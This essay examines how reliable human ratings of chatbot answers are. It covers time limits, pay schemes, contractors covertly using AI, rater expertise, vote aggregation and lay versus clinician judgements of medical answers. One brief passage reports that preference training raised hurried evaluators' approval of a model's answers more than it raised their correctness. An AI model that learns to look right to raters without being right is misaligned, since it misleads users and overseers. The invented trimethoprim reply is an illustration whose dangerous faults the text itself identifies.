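More time does not always improve people's judgements. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, asked crowd workers whether documents were relevant to a search query. Time limits improved the workers' agreement with editors' judgements, and results were best with 25 to 30 seconds per document.

Relevance is easier to judge quickly than truth, however, because people can usually see what a document is about by skimming it. *Hear Me Out* (2023) cites a study in which people spent about 10 seconds on a 100-word document and 25 seconds on a 1,000-word one. They covered the longer document at 40 words a second, about ten times normal reading speed. A rater who skimmed a chatbot's response that quickly could tell whether it answered the question but would easily miss a wrong number.

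*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment closer to fact-checking, because people had to find evidence in a text too long to read in the time available. In the main experiment, 194 crowd workers chose between two answers to a question about a passage, typically a science fiction story of about 5,000 words. They had 90 seconds with the text. In pilot tests, accuracy was almost the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and slightly worse with 120 than with 90. Most workers in the main experiment answered before the timer ran out, and those who took longer on average were no more accurate.

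Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that 120 seconds may still have been too short. At about 240 words a minute, reading the whole story would take 21 minutes, so an extra minute covers only another 5% of it. Short extracts that other people had picked out as evidence showed the workers where to look, which helped them more than another 30 seconds would have.

Fast raters aren't necessarily careless. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments* (2016), workers who judged 30 documents in less than 500 seconds, or about 17 seconds each, all scored below 80% for accuracy. Among workers who took longer, speed was a poor guide to quality. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) found that slower judgements were better for some items, worse for others and about the same for the rest. A rater may take a long time over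 an item because they are being careful, are confused or are taking a break.

Annotators also got faster with practice in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), where they judged whether sources supported machine-written text. As their average times fell, the quality of their work on summaries rose, but their work on descriptions of tables did not improve steadily.

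One annotator in the story-rating study, an English major and professional reader, worked unusually fast. Leaving out this person's ratings changed the overall result about as much as leaving out those of much slower annotators. But the annotators were judging fiction, so this doesn't show that a fast reader would also be good at catching factual errors.

A minimum time can at least screen out people who click without reading, but Wu and Aji's 20-second minimum was short. A rater would have to read 600 words a minute to finish two 100-word answers in that time.

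Short time limits may be riskier with models trained on human preferences. Wen and colleagues found that such training raised time-limited evaluators' approval of a model's answers more than it raised the answers' correctness.

None of these experiments compared 15 minutes with 30 for raters who check facts online, so we can't tell from them how much accuracy GlobalLogic lost, if any, by halving the timer. The most likely explanation for the mixed results is that extra time helps when raters use it to look things up and have enough to finish. Another 30 seconds isn't enough to check a 5,000-word story, but raters could check two short responses with another 15 minutes.

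### Pay and speed targets

Paying a fixed amount per task gives workers an incentive to rush, and a bonus for accuracy may not remove it. Parrish and colleagues paid 15 cents per judgement plus 40 cents for each correct answer, a scheme they designed to discourage guessing. A worker who got 65% right would earn an average of 41 cents per question, while one who guessed between the two answers would get 50% right and earn 35 cents. If the careful worker took 90 seconds per question and the guesser took 30, the careful worker would earn $16.40 an hour and the guesser $42. The bonus was therefore not enough by itself, and the researchers also planted questions to catch inattentive workers.

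Most people who rate chatbot responses get no such bonus, because nobody knows the correct score in advance. Looking something up takes the rater's time and effort, but the developer gets the benefit.

Victoria told Bianet that her client withheld pay for tasks that went over the time limit. Suppose a rater earns $30 an hour and has 15 minutes per task, so each task pays $7.50. If a task takes 20 minutes and only the extra five go unpaid, the rater effectively earns $22.50 an hour. If the client withholds pay for the whole task, the rater earns nothing for it. Either way, a rater who finds a doubtful claim in the fourteenth minute has a good reason not to check it. The rule penalizes raters most on difficult responses, which need the most checking.

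Raters paid by the hour don't lose money on a slow task, but they may be fired for it if their employer tracks speed. Jackson-Artis said she was trying to get her answers right when team leaders complained about her pace. Salomons, who had worked in government and told his staff there to double- and triple-check their work, called time limits on work that needs accuracy "a crazy reverse incentive".

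A shortage of work adds to the pressure, because workers who are short of tasks can't easily risk a reputation for being slow. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Victoria's client tripled the number of workers on her project, and she went from billing 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks combined.

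Several of these workers say they rushed, but none of the sources measures how rushing affected their ratings. Confident tone and extra detail swayed raters in the earlier experiments, and probably have a stronger effect when raters have no time to check facts.

### Raters who use AI

A rater can also save time by asking a chatbot to do the rating. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a 404 Media report, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than 10,000 people. All three said reviewers must not use AI in their work, and two said people had lost their jobs for using it. One claimed that colleagues use AI "all the time" and that "tons" of them had been caught.

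Some contractors review the work of others for AI use. Their instructions forbid them to use AI-detection software, which the document describes as unreliable, or to tell contractors why they are under suspicion. Reviewers look instead for signs such as repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. Google's raters, by contrast, describe getting into trouble for being slow.

One contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The contractor said they needed "a little boost" and found no joy in the job, and did not mention a timer. Time pressure is a plausible reason to use a chatbot, but boredom may be just as important. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, said they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

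Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it catches. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI, which a company spokeswoman said some had done. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in Cox's report, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

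These accounts show that some raters use AI but not how many. For a different task, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers they paid to summarize research abstracts had used a language model. They based the estimate on the workers' keystrokes and a classifier that recognizes machine-written text.

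The rate of AI use among raters could be lower, because choosing between two responses takes less effort than writing a summary, or higher, because chatbots have improved a great deal since 2023. Veselovsky and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to tasks that suit language models less well. AI use is also harder to detect in ratings than in written critiques, because a score such as 5 out of 7 contains no wording that a reviewer could find suspicious.

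Using a chatbot to check facts is sometimes reasonable, but it is risky for a rater who can't tell when the chatbot is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowd workers checked claims, some with a language model's verdict and explanation. The workers relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. A chatbot that checks its own response may repeat the same error in its explanation.

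Hidden AI use can also make ratings look more reliable than they are. Suppose two raters working independently agree on 70% of comparisons, and 40% of raters secretly ask the same chatbot, which always gives the same answer to the same question. In 16% of pairs (0.4 × 0.4), both raters will have asked the chatbot and will always agree. If every other pair still agrees 70% of the time, overall agreement rises to about 75% (0.16 + 0.84 × 0.70). The increase comes from the chatbot's consistency and would appear even if its answers were wrong.

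## Subject expertise, and whether many raters make up for its lack

A rating project may call someone an expert because they have a credential, know the exact subject or are skilled at rating. A doctorate in chemistry is a credential, but an experienced psychiatric nurse is more likely than most chemists to know which painkillers are risky for someone who takes lithium. Skilled raters follow the guidelines closely, look up doubtful claims and use the scale consistently across responses. Many people are strong in one of these respects and weak in the others.

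### What a degree guarantees

Recruiters probably rely so much on credentials because they can check them in minutes. GlobalLogic's super raters and the graduates in Wu and Aji's experiment all qualified by their level of degree. A degree in the right field is better evidence of expertise, but two people who have one can still disagree a great deal.

In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) recruited two volunteers in each of five broad fields, all with at least a bachelor's degree in the field. The volunteers judged, in all, 958 claims that two AI models had made about scientific concepts, with a survey paper and web search results for reference. The researchers also filtered the topics to suit the volunteers. Even so, the two people in each field agreed on whether a claim was factual only 72% of the time overall (kappa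 0.30).

Agreement varied a lot between fields, with a kappa of 0.57 in the life sciences but 0.06 in the arts and humanities. The two arts and humanities volunteers agreed on 73% of claims, when chance alone would have produced about 71%. The low kappa may be due more to the field than to the volunteers, since what counts as a fact is less clear in philosophy than in biology. But Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a bachelor's degree falls short of the standard for peer review and may not be enough for highly specialized concepts.

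Closer subject expertise changes ratings differently depending on the criterion. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared an automated judge of AI-written research reports with "near-experts", whose knowledge loosely matched the report's subject, and "deep experts", whose knowledge closely matched it. The automated judge agreed with near-experts 43.3% of the time and with deep experts 54.7% of the time on whether answers were relevant. It agreed less with deep experts than with near-experts on whether the citations covered the claims that needed them. People who know a literature well seem to have more specific expectations about how much support a claim should have.

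The automated judge's scores correlated more strongly with those of near-experts than with those of deep experts. A developer who tests an automated judge against people with only a general background in the field could therefore overestimate its quality.

Skill at rating can sometimes replace subject knowledge. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the labels that subject specialists, attentive non-expert coders, crowd workers and language models gave to the same texts. Specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the language models mostly agreed on a label, but 60% of the time where the models disagreed. The coders agreed with one another about as often as the specialists on the first set of texts, and their agreement fell similarly on the second. Across three studies, the coders disagreed with the original expert labels no more than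 they disagreed with one another.

This is good news for tasks that consist of applying definitions to a text. It is less relevant to fact-checking, because raters cannot tell whether a sentence about kidney function is true by careful reading alone.

### How specialists choose between answers

Someone who cannot answer a question may still be able to judge an answer to it. Few people can find the two prime factors of a large number by hand, but anyone with a calculator can multiply two proposed factors to check them. Similarly, a rater can look up the names and figures in a chatbot's response. But a well-written explanation may persuade the rater, a risk that someone answering the question themselves doesn't face. To notice that an answer is incomplete, the rater also has to know roughly what a complete one would contain, which is close to being able to answer the question.

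In one example from *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023), an expert compared two answers to the question of why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. The expert preferred the answer that mentioned hormones and environmental factors to the one that offered a single theory, but pointed out that both had left out a major cause, genetics. A non-expert could have seen that one answer listed more causes, but probably not that both were incomplete.

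The researchers hired 13 experts in seven fields through the freelancing site Upwork. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in the field and had worked in it, for example by teaching it. They compared 140 pairs of answers to questions from two Reddit forums. Some pairs set a popular human answer against a less popular one, and others set a human answer against one by GPT-3. The experts wrote a paragraph justifying each of their 260 choices and reported spending 15 to 30 minutes per question. At $3.25 a question, they earned $6.50 to $13 an hour, less than a GlobalLogic generalist.

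On average, the experts preferred GPT-3's answer 61.8% of the time. The figure was 90% in economics and law but 24.4% in history, which had the longest and most complex questions and human answers. Most fields had only ten pairs of answers, so the 90% for law means that one expert preferred GPT-3's answer in nine of ten pairs.

Four of the fields had more than one expert. Agreement between experts (kappa) was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history, so even experts often chose different answers. Xu and colleagues argue that experts can disagree without any of them being at fault. An expert who cares most about completeness and one who cares most about ease of understanding can both read a pair of answers correctly and still choose differently.

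That is a reasonable defence of disagreement about which answer is better overall, but it doesn't cover missed errors. In another comparison, an expert noticed an answer's false claim that blood thinners break down clots. If a second expert had disagreed because they missed this error, the cause would have been a mistake rather than a difference in values. A single overall preference doesn't show which of these caused a disagreement.

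The researchers also compared 50 of the experts' justifications with 50 by crowd workers who had rated answers for WebGPT. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times and the crowd workers 20 times. The experts gave completeness as a decisive reason 12 times and the crowd workers 6 times. Both groups were equally likely to base a decision on how easy the answer was to follow. Crowd workers were much more likely to cite conciseness or specific details, which anyone can judge by reading.

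The two groups judged different questions, and the experts' justifications were about three times as long, which left more room for reasons of every kind. But length can't explain why crowd workers cited conciseness more often, so the groups probably did have different priorities. Still, the reasons raters give are an imperfect guide to their choices, since crowd workers picked the longer answer slightly more often than the shorter over the whole WebGPT dataset.

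The crowd workers also checked facts differently, mostly by looking for each statement in the documents that WebGPT had retrieved. Their verdicts on factuality were therefore closer to verdicts on groundedness and covered only part of the answer.

### Google's rule against skipping

In December 2024, Google told GlobalLogic that its contractors should stop skipping prompts on subjects they did not know. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes the change, based on a TechCrunch report on internal guidance. Under the old guidelines, raters who lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" were to skip the task. The new guidelines said, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were instead to rate the parts they understood and note that they did not know the subject. They could still skip a task if much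 of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, "when taken in aggregate", help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to judge only what they understood.

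Google is right that much of a rater's work needs no special knowledge. A person who has never studied astrophysics can see that a table is broken or that a response ignores half the question. But some raters say they also had to judge accuracy on subjects they did not know. A super rater on the US west coast told Bansal in 2025 that he received several questions a day he was not qualified to handle. Two recent ones were about astrophysics and mathematics, subjects he said he had "no knowledge" of, and his instructions were to check accuracy. If his account is typical, the rule did not work as Google described.

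The instruction "Rate the parts you understand" is also harder to follow than it sounds, because a rater can understand a sentence without knowing whether it is true. Any adult can understand a sentence that gives the daily dose of a blood-pressure drug in milligrams, so a conscientious rater might reasonably count it as a part they understand and rate a wrong dose as accurate.

The notes could help if Google used them to discard a rater's accuracy score or to send the response to a specialist. Google's reply to Engadget mentions neither. Raters can also note only the gaps in their knowledge that they are aware of. Someone who wrongly believes that antibiotics cure colds has no reason to add a note to a response that makes the same claim.

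Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a test it released that week, which checks whether a model's responses are accurate with respect to documents it was given. Such a test can reduce the amount of checking raters have to do. But it checks responses only against those documents, so it would not reveal that a document is out of date or that a response given without any document is false.

The contractor's objection has weak points too, because it assumes that somebody better was available and that a skipped task would reach them. This was partly true at GlobalLogic, where workers told Bansal that the super raters included small groups with highly specialized knowledge, among them people with physics doctorates. But a skipped task might also go to another generalist who knew just as little and did not skip it.

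The benefit of skipping therefore depends on how well raters know their own limits. In a hypothetical pool of 100 raters, 5 specialists would judge a certain response correctly 90% of the time and the other 95 people 40% of the time. If nobody may skip, the average accuracy is 42.5%. If every non-specialist skips, it is 90%. If four in five non-specialists skip, the 19 overconfident ones who remain bring the average down to about 50%.

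Better incentives could encourage people to skip questions they are unsure of. *Double or Nothing* (2014) describes a payment scheme that uses test questions with known answers. In one version, there are three test questions and the reward starts at 10 cents. Each correct answer doubles it, up to 80 cents, a wrong answer reduces it to nothing, and skipping leaves it unchanged. Answering therefore raises a worker's expected reward only if they think they are more than 50% likely to be right. If each correct answer raised the reward by 25% instead, the threshold would be 80%.

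The scheme rewards workers for admitting doubt, but it doesn't help when they are wrong and feel no doubt. It also needs test questions with known answers, and for specialist subjects a specialist has to supply those answers. Without such incentives, if raters can skip prompts without penalty, those on a short timer may also skip prompts that take a long time to judge, including some they are well qualified to judge.

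### What a majority vote can fix

Google's appeal to aggregate ratings depends on a mathematical result that goes back to the eighteenth century. If each of five raters independently has a probability p of judging a claim correctly, the probability that at least three of them do so is

P = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

The first term is the chance that all five raters are right, the second that exactly four are, and the third that exactly three are. For p = 0.7, the sum is 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309, or about 84%, so a majority vote of five mediocre raters is right considerably more often than one rater alone. With 25 raters, the figure is 98%.

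For p = 0.4, the same formula gives 32% for five raters and 15% for 25, both worse than the 40% for a single rater. A majority vote amplifies the raters' tendency, whether they are more often right or more often wrong.

Even raters who do well on average can do much worse than random guessing, with accuracy well below 50%, when they judge whether a particular response is true or false. They may share a misconception, or a confident and well-written response may mislead most of them in the same way.

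An average accuracy of 70% can therefore be misleading. For example, a batch might contain 60 easy claims, which each rater judges correctly 90% of the time, and 40 deceptive ones, which each rater judges correctly 40% of the time. The table shows how many claims each method gets right on average.

| | One rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy claims | 54 | 59.5 | 60 |
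| 40 deceptive claims | 16 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| All 100 claims | 70 | 72 | 66 |

A single rater gets 70 of the 100 claims right, as in the first calculation. But a majority of five gets only 72 right instead of 84, and a majority of 25 gets 66 instead of 98, fewer than a single rater. The majority of 25 removes the few mistakes on easy claims, but also about 60% of the correct verdicts on deceptive ones. Raters may also agree more closely on both kinds of claim than they would by guessing independently, so the batch could look reliable.

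Averaging scores on a scale has the same limitation. If every rater's score contains a shared bias b and an independent error with standard deviation s, then the average of n raters has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/n.

Averaging the ratings of more people reduces their independent error but not the bias they share. If the bias is half a point and the independent error has a standard deviation of one point, the expected squared error is 1.25 for one rater and 0.29 for 25, and it can never fall below 0.25 however many raters are added.

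*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found a bias of this kind in crowd workers, who consistently gave higher scores for empathy than trained experts did. Weighted kappa, which treats near misses as partial agreement, had a median of only 0.33 between the two groups and ranged from 0.1 to 0.63 across the qualities they judged. The paper suggests that lay people give speakers credit for meaning well, while experts look at what the message does. Hiring more crowd workers would measure lay opinion more precisely but would not bring it closer to expert opinion.

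A shared bias does not always matter for Google's stated purpose, which is measuring how well its systems work. If raters score every response half a point too high, the gap between two versions of Gemini stays the same. But the bias distorts the comparison when it depends on something that differs between the versions, such as a confident tone. So the defence is sound for careless mistakes and uniform leniency, but it doesn't resolve the contractor's worry about what raters cannot know.

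### Where crowds have matched experts

Groups of non-experts have equalled experts in several studies. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, collected ten crowd judgements per item on five language tasks that already had expert labels. In one task, people scored how strongly news headlines expressed various emotions. A single expert agreed with the other experts more closely than a single crowd worker did, but on average the combined scores of four crowd workers agreed with them as well as one expert's did.

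Two crowd workers were enough to match the expert on anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise took nine. On fear, even ten crowd workers fell slightly short, with a correlation of 0.69 compared with the expert's 0.71. The researchers paid $2 for all 7,000 scores.

In another task, crowd workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, such as whether "Crude Oil Prices Slump" implies that oil prices drop. The majority of ten workers matched the expert label 89.7% of the time, while experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of items in parts of the same dataset. In a third task, workers chose the meaning of the word "president" in 177 passages, and their majority differed from the official label only once. In that case the official label was wrong. It identified the president of Egypt as the head of a company, and the workers voted nine to one against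 it.

Snow and colleagues chose tasks they thought non-experts would learn naturally. Any fluent English speaker has practised them for years, so individual accuracy starts above 50% and most mistakes are slips that different people make on different items. Majority voting works best under these conditions. The results are good evidence that a crowd can judge whether a response is rude or contradicts itself, but they are little evidence of whether it can judge if a drug dose is correct.

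A later study, *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), is closer to the work of AI raters because it concerned factual accuracy. It used 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. On Mechanical Turk, 1,128 Americans each rated 20 of the articles after reading only the headline and opening sentences. Half of these raters also saw the publisher's name. Each rating took 36 seconds on average.

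All three fact-checkers chose the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for just 49% of articles, and their accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. The researchers used this correlation as a benchmark. When lay people could see the publisher, the average score of 8 of them had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which is not significantly below the benchmark. With 22 people, the correlation was 0.66, which is significantly above it.

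The comparison slightly flatters the crowd, because its scores are set against the average of three fact-checkers, which is less erratic than one fact-checker's scores. If all fact-checkers correlate with one another at 0.62, a fourth would be expected to correlate with the average of the other three at

0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) ≈ 0.72.

In a like-for-like comparison, 22 lay people did almost as well as one fact-checker, even though they had done no research. Allen and colleagues put the cost of ten ratings at about 90 cents per article.

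It worked partly because the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, so when members of each party believed stories that suited their side, the errors tended to cancel out. Misconceptions about medicine or tax law don't usually divide evenly between opposing sides. If nearly everyone holds the same mistaken belief about a drug, no way of selecting lay people will balance it. Allen and colleagues warn of a related problem in politics, that a majority might certify untruths about a minority group.

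The material also suited lay readers. The researchers left out 299 articles that made no factual claim in the headline or opening, so raters always had a specific claim to judge. Many of the claims were about public affairs, which most adults know something about. An implausible headline is also often a useful clue, but this kind of clue is less helpful with chatbots, because their false claims tend to be plausible.

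Crowds did better on articles that the fact-checkers had agreed about. A crowd of 26 correctly classified 82.6% of those articles as true or not true, compared with 74.2% of the articles on which the fact-checkers had disagreed. Allen and colleagues stress that individuals often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well. This matters for commercial rating projects that collect one or two ratings per response, because they rely on individuals.

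People who knew more about politics agreed with the fact-checkers more, but a crowd of 26 made up entirely of such people was not significantly better than a mixed one. Their main advantage was that about half as many of them were enough to match the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. This suggests that better-informed lay raters are not always worth paying for, although using them can reduce the number needed. But averaging cannot supply knowledge that none of the raters has.

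### Weighting raters by skill

A simple majority vote counts careless and excellent raters equally. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) notes that this can work badly when most workers are inaccurate or when their accuracy varies widely. The classic alternative is in Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). Their method estimates each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers, as with patient records, where different observers may write down different answers.

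Applied to true-or-false claims, the method works roughly as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each claim as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate how often each rater marks a claim as false when the provisional answer is "false", and how often when it is "true".
3. Use these rates to weight the votes and recalculate the probability that each claim is false.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

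The weighting in the third step follows Bayes' rule. Start with the odds that any claim in the batch is false. Then, for each rater, multiply by

P(this rater's vote if the claim is false) / P(this rater's vote if the claim is true).

It is useful to know separately how often raters flag false claims and how often they flag true ones, because they rarely flag errors. Consider five raters who each flag 30% of false claims and 5% of true ones. Each flag multiplies the odds that a claim is false by 0.30 / 0.05 = 6, while each pass divides them by only 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36. Suppose that 10% of claims are false, which gives starting odds of 1 to 9, and that two raters flag a claim while three pass it. The odds become (1/9) × 6² / 1.36³, or about 1.6, so the claim has a 62% probability of being false, even though a majority vote would have passed it.

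The method depends on the assumption that raters' responses are independent given the true answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this a simplification of reality that has nonetheless proved very useful. The assumption fails when raters share a misconception, and the method then makes matters worse, because it estimates each rater's skill from their agreement with the others.

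In a hypothetical example, four generalists and a pharmacist rate 100 claims about medicines. The generalists all get the same 60 claims right and the same 40 wrong, while the pharmacist gets all 100 right. In the first step, the generalists outvote the pharmacist on the 40 claims they get wrong, so the provisional answers match the generalists' verdicts on all 100. The second step therefore estimates the generalists' accuracy at 100% and the pharmacist's at 60%. Repeating the steps changes nothing. The method ends up with 40 wrong answers, gives no sign of the errors, and ranks the most accurate rater last.

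Raters whose skill depends on the subject cause a further problem. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case with two types of item and two types of worker in which the weighted method does worse than a plain majority vote. The majority vote approaches the correct labels exponentially fast, which the weighted method cannot do. Using a separate weight for each type of item is not a simple remedy because, as the paper points out, the workers' types are also unknown. A similar difficulty would arise in rating AI responses if a batch mixed tax questions with medical ones and each rater had only one overall weight.

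Snow and colleagues measured each worker's error rates on a small number of items with expert labels, rather than judging skill by agreement, and used those rates to weight the worker's votes on other items. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.0% on whether one sentence followed from another and by 3.4% on the order of events in a text. With enough expert-labelled claims about medicines, the same approach would identify the pharmacist. It still needs experts to label a sample of the claims, and the sample has to include the kind of claim that non-experts get wrong.

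Google's notes could have been used to weight raters' votes. If a rater says they know nothing about a subject, their vote on the response's accuracy could count for less, while their vote on its formatting counts in full. Each rater's weight would then vary by task without having to be estimated, but this would depend on how honestly and how well raters assess themselves.

### When raters settle their differences in a meeting

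Votes are independent only if raters reach them separately. A GlobalLogic worker told Bansal that after raters submitted their scores, other raters received the same cases. If the scores did not match, the raters met to agree on one answer. The worker said the more forceful rater bullied the other into giving way. This is one worker's description, but Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies the people behind AI systems, told Bansal that this is a known risk. He said discussion can improve accuracy, but people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway the group.

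Whether meeting to settle disagreements makes raters more accurate depends on why they change their minds. If two raters are each right about 70% of claims and make independent mistakes, both are right 49% of the time, both are wrong 9% of the time, and they disagree on the remaining 42%. If better evidence usually persuades them, so that the correct rater wins four-fifths of the disagreements, accuracy rises to 49% + 0.8 × 42%, or about 83%. If the more forceful rater wins and forcefulness is unrelated to being right, half the disagreements end correctly and accuracy is 49% + 21% = 70%, the same as for one rater working alone.

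Agreement on the final scores is 100% in both cases, up from 58% before the meeting. Kappa calculated from the final scores would be perfect whether the raters had compared evidence or one of them had simply given in. A project that keeps the original scores can still measure how often its raters agreed before meeting. It can also check a sample of the changed scores against a specialist's verdict to see whether the meetings tend to correct mistakes or spread them.

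## Ratings of health answers by lay people and by clinicians

One of the Google raters Bansal interviewed had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer under pressure to work faster, though she was not an expert on the subject. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, she imagined someone sitting in a car after a diagnosis and "googling what I'm editing". Google usually responds that ratings do not directly affect its models, but that doesn't fit her case well because, by her account, she was editing medical text as well as scoring it.

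Google's rule against skipping unfamiliar subjects makes lay raters more likely to be given medical answers to rate. A conscientious rater can still check parts of such an answer, but some faults are much easier to find than others.

### Faults in an invented answer

Suppose a 71-year-old woman who takes methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis tells a chatbot that it has hurt to urinate for two days. Since this morning she has also been shivery, with pain in one side of her back. She has some trimethoprim, an antibiotic, left over from last year and asks how to take it. The chatbot replies:

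> Trimethoprim is a common treatment for urinary infections. Take 200 mg four times a day for three days, and drink plenty of water. Be sure to finish the full seven-day course, even if you feel better sooner. Some people feel sick or get a rash. If you still have symptoms in a week, make an appointment with your doctor.

| Fault | What a rater needs to find it |
|---|---|
| The course lasts three days in one sentence and seven in another. | Careful reading |
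| The reply ignores the fact that the tablets are a year old. | Careful reading |
| The usual British dose is 200 mg twice a day, not four times. | A web search for the dose |
| Trimethoprim taken with methotrexate can stop the bone marrow making blood cells, sometimes fatally, but the reply gives no warning. | Clinical knowledge, or a search for the two drugs together |
| Shivering and back pain suggest that the infection has reached a kidney, and methotrexate can weaken the immune system. She needs help today, not in a week. | Clinical knowledge |

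A search for both drug names would bring up the warning in seconds, but the reply never mentions methotrexate, so a rater who checks its claims one by one has no reason to look it up. The advice to wait a week is even harder to fault, because it would be reasonable for a mild infection.

If the chatbot corrected the dose, gave one consistent course length and told her to check the expiry date, most lay raters would find nothing wrong. The reply would still be dangerous for her, even though every sentence would suit a typical patient.

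### Lay trust in inaccurate answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether lay people respond to the accuracy of medical answers. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had the language model GPT-3 answer each one. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). The researchers used these judgments to class 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. The journal NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

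The researchers ran three experiments with about 100 online participants each. Every participant read ten questions, each with one answer, drawn from 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. Their accuracy was close to chance: 50% for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

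In the second experiment, the participants did not know who had written the answers and judged their quality:

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

High-accuracy AI answers did significantly better than doctors' answers on the first three measures. Low-accuracy AI answers did not differ significantly from doctors' answers on any of the four. Participants rated the high-accuracy answers a little above the low-accuracy ones, but called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid. Length can't explain these results, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words.

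The third experiment added a label naming the supposed source. The label made little difference overall, but participants trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them.

The accuracy labels are the weakest part of the study. One "yes" and three "maybes" were enough to put an answer in the low-accuracy group, so "low accuracy" includes doubtful answers as well as wrong ones. The physicians who set the labels also knew that an AI had written the answers. In a further test, physicians who knew the source of the answers rated the AI's as much less accurate than doctors', but those who did not know found no significant difference. Some answers that lay people seemed to overtrust may therefore have been more accurate than their label.

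PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* points out that doctors on such forums answer voluntarily and probably aren't trying to write the most thorough answer they can. This weakens the comparison with doctors, because matching these answers is easier than matching a doctor's best effort.

GPT-3 is also long out of date. Shekar and colleagues argue that their findings extend to newer models, which can still invent facts. That is plausible for how people judge wrong answers, but not for how often they encounter them. In Penn State's more recent *Calling Doctor GPT*, nine physicians judged 76.2% of 212 AI answers accurate. This figure probably understates everyday accuracy, because the models date from 2024 or earlier and the answers came from a competition that offered a prize for the response most likely to cause harm.

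### Patients and specialists on the same answers

In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from a German website where specialists answer patients, 20 in each of five medical fields, and had GPT-4 answer them as well. Sixty-four patients from a hospital and local practices rated the empathy and usefulness of both sets of answers from one to five stars, without knowing who had written them. Each answer received 20 patient ratings. Three specialists in the relevant field gave the same two ratings, and also rated how correct each answer was and said whether it contained potentially harmful advice.

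On average, patients gave ChatGPT's answers 4.04 stars for usefulness and those of the website's doctors 2.98. The specialists also preferred ChatGPT's answers and rated them higher for correctness, at 4.51 against 3.55.

At least one specialist flagged 16 of ChatGPT's 100 answers as potentially harmful. The specialists rated the flagged answers less useful than the others (3.93 versus 4.59), while the patients rated both kinds about the same. Armbruster and colleagues conclude that patients cannot recognize the danger by themselves. They give the example of gallstones larger than 3 cm, which make later cancer more likely. Medical guidelines include this risk, but few patients would know to check them.

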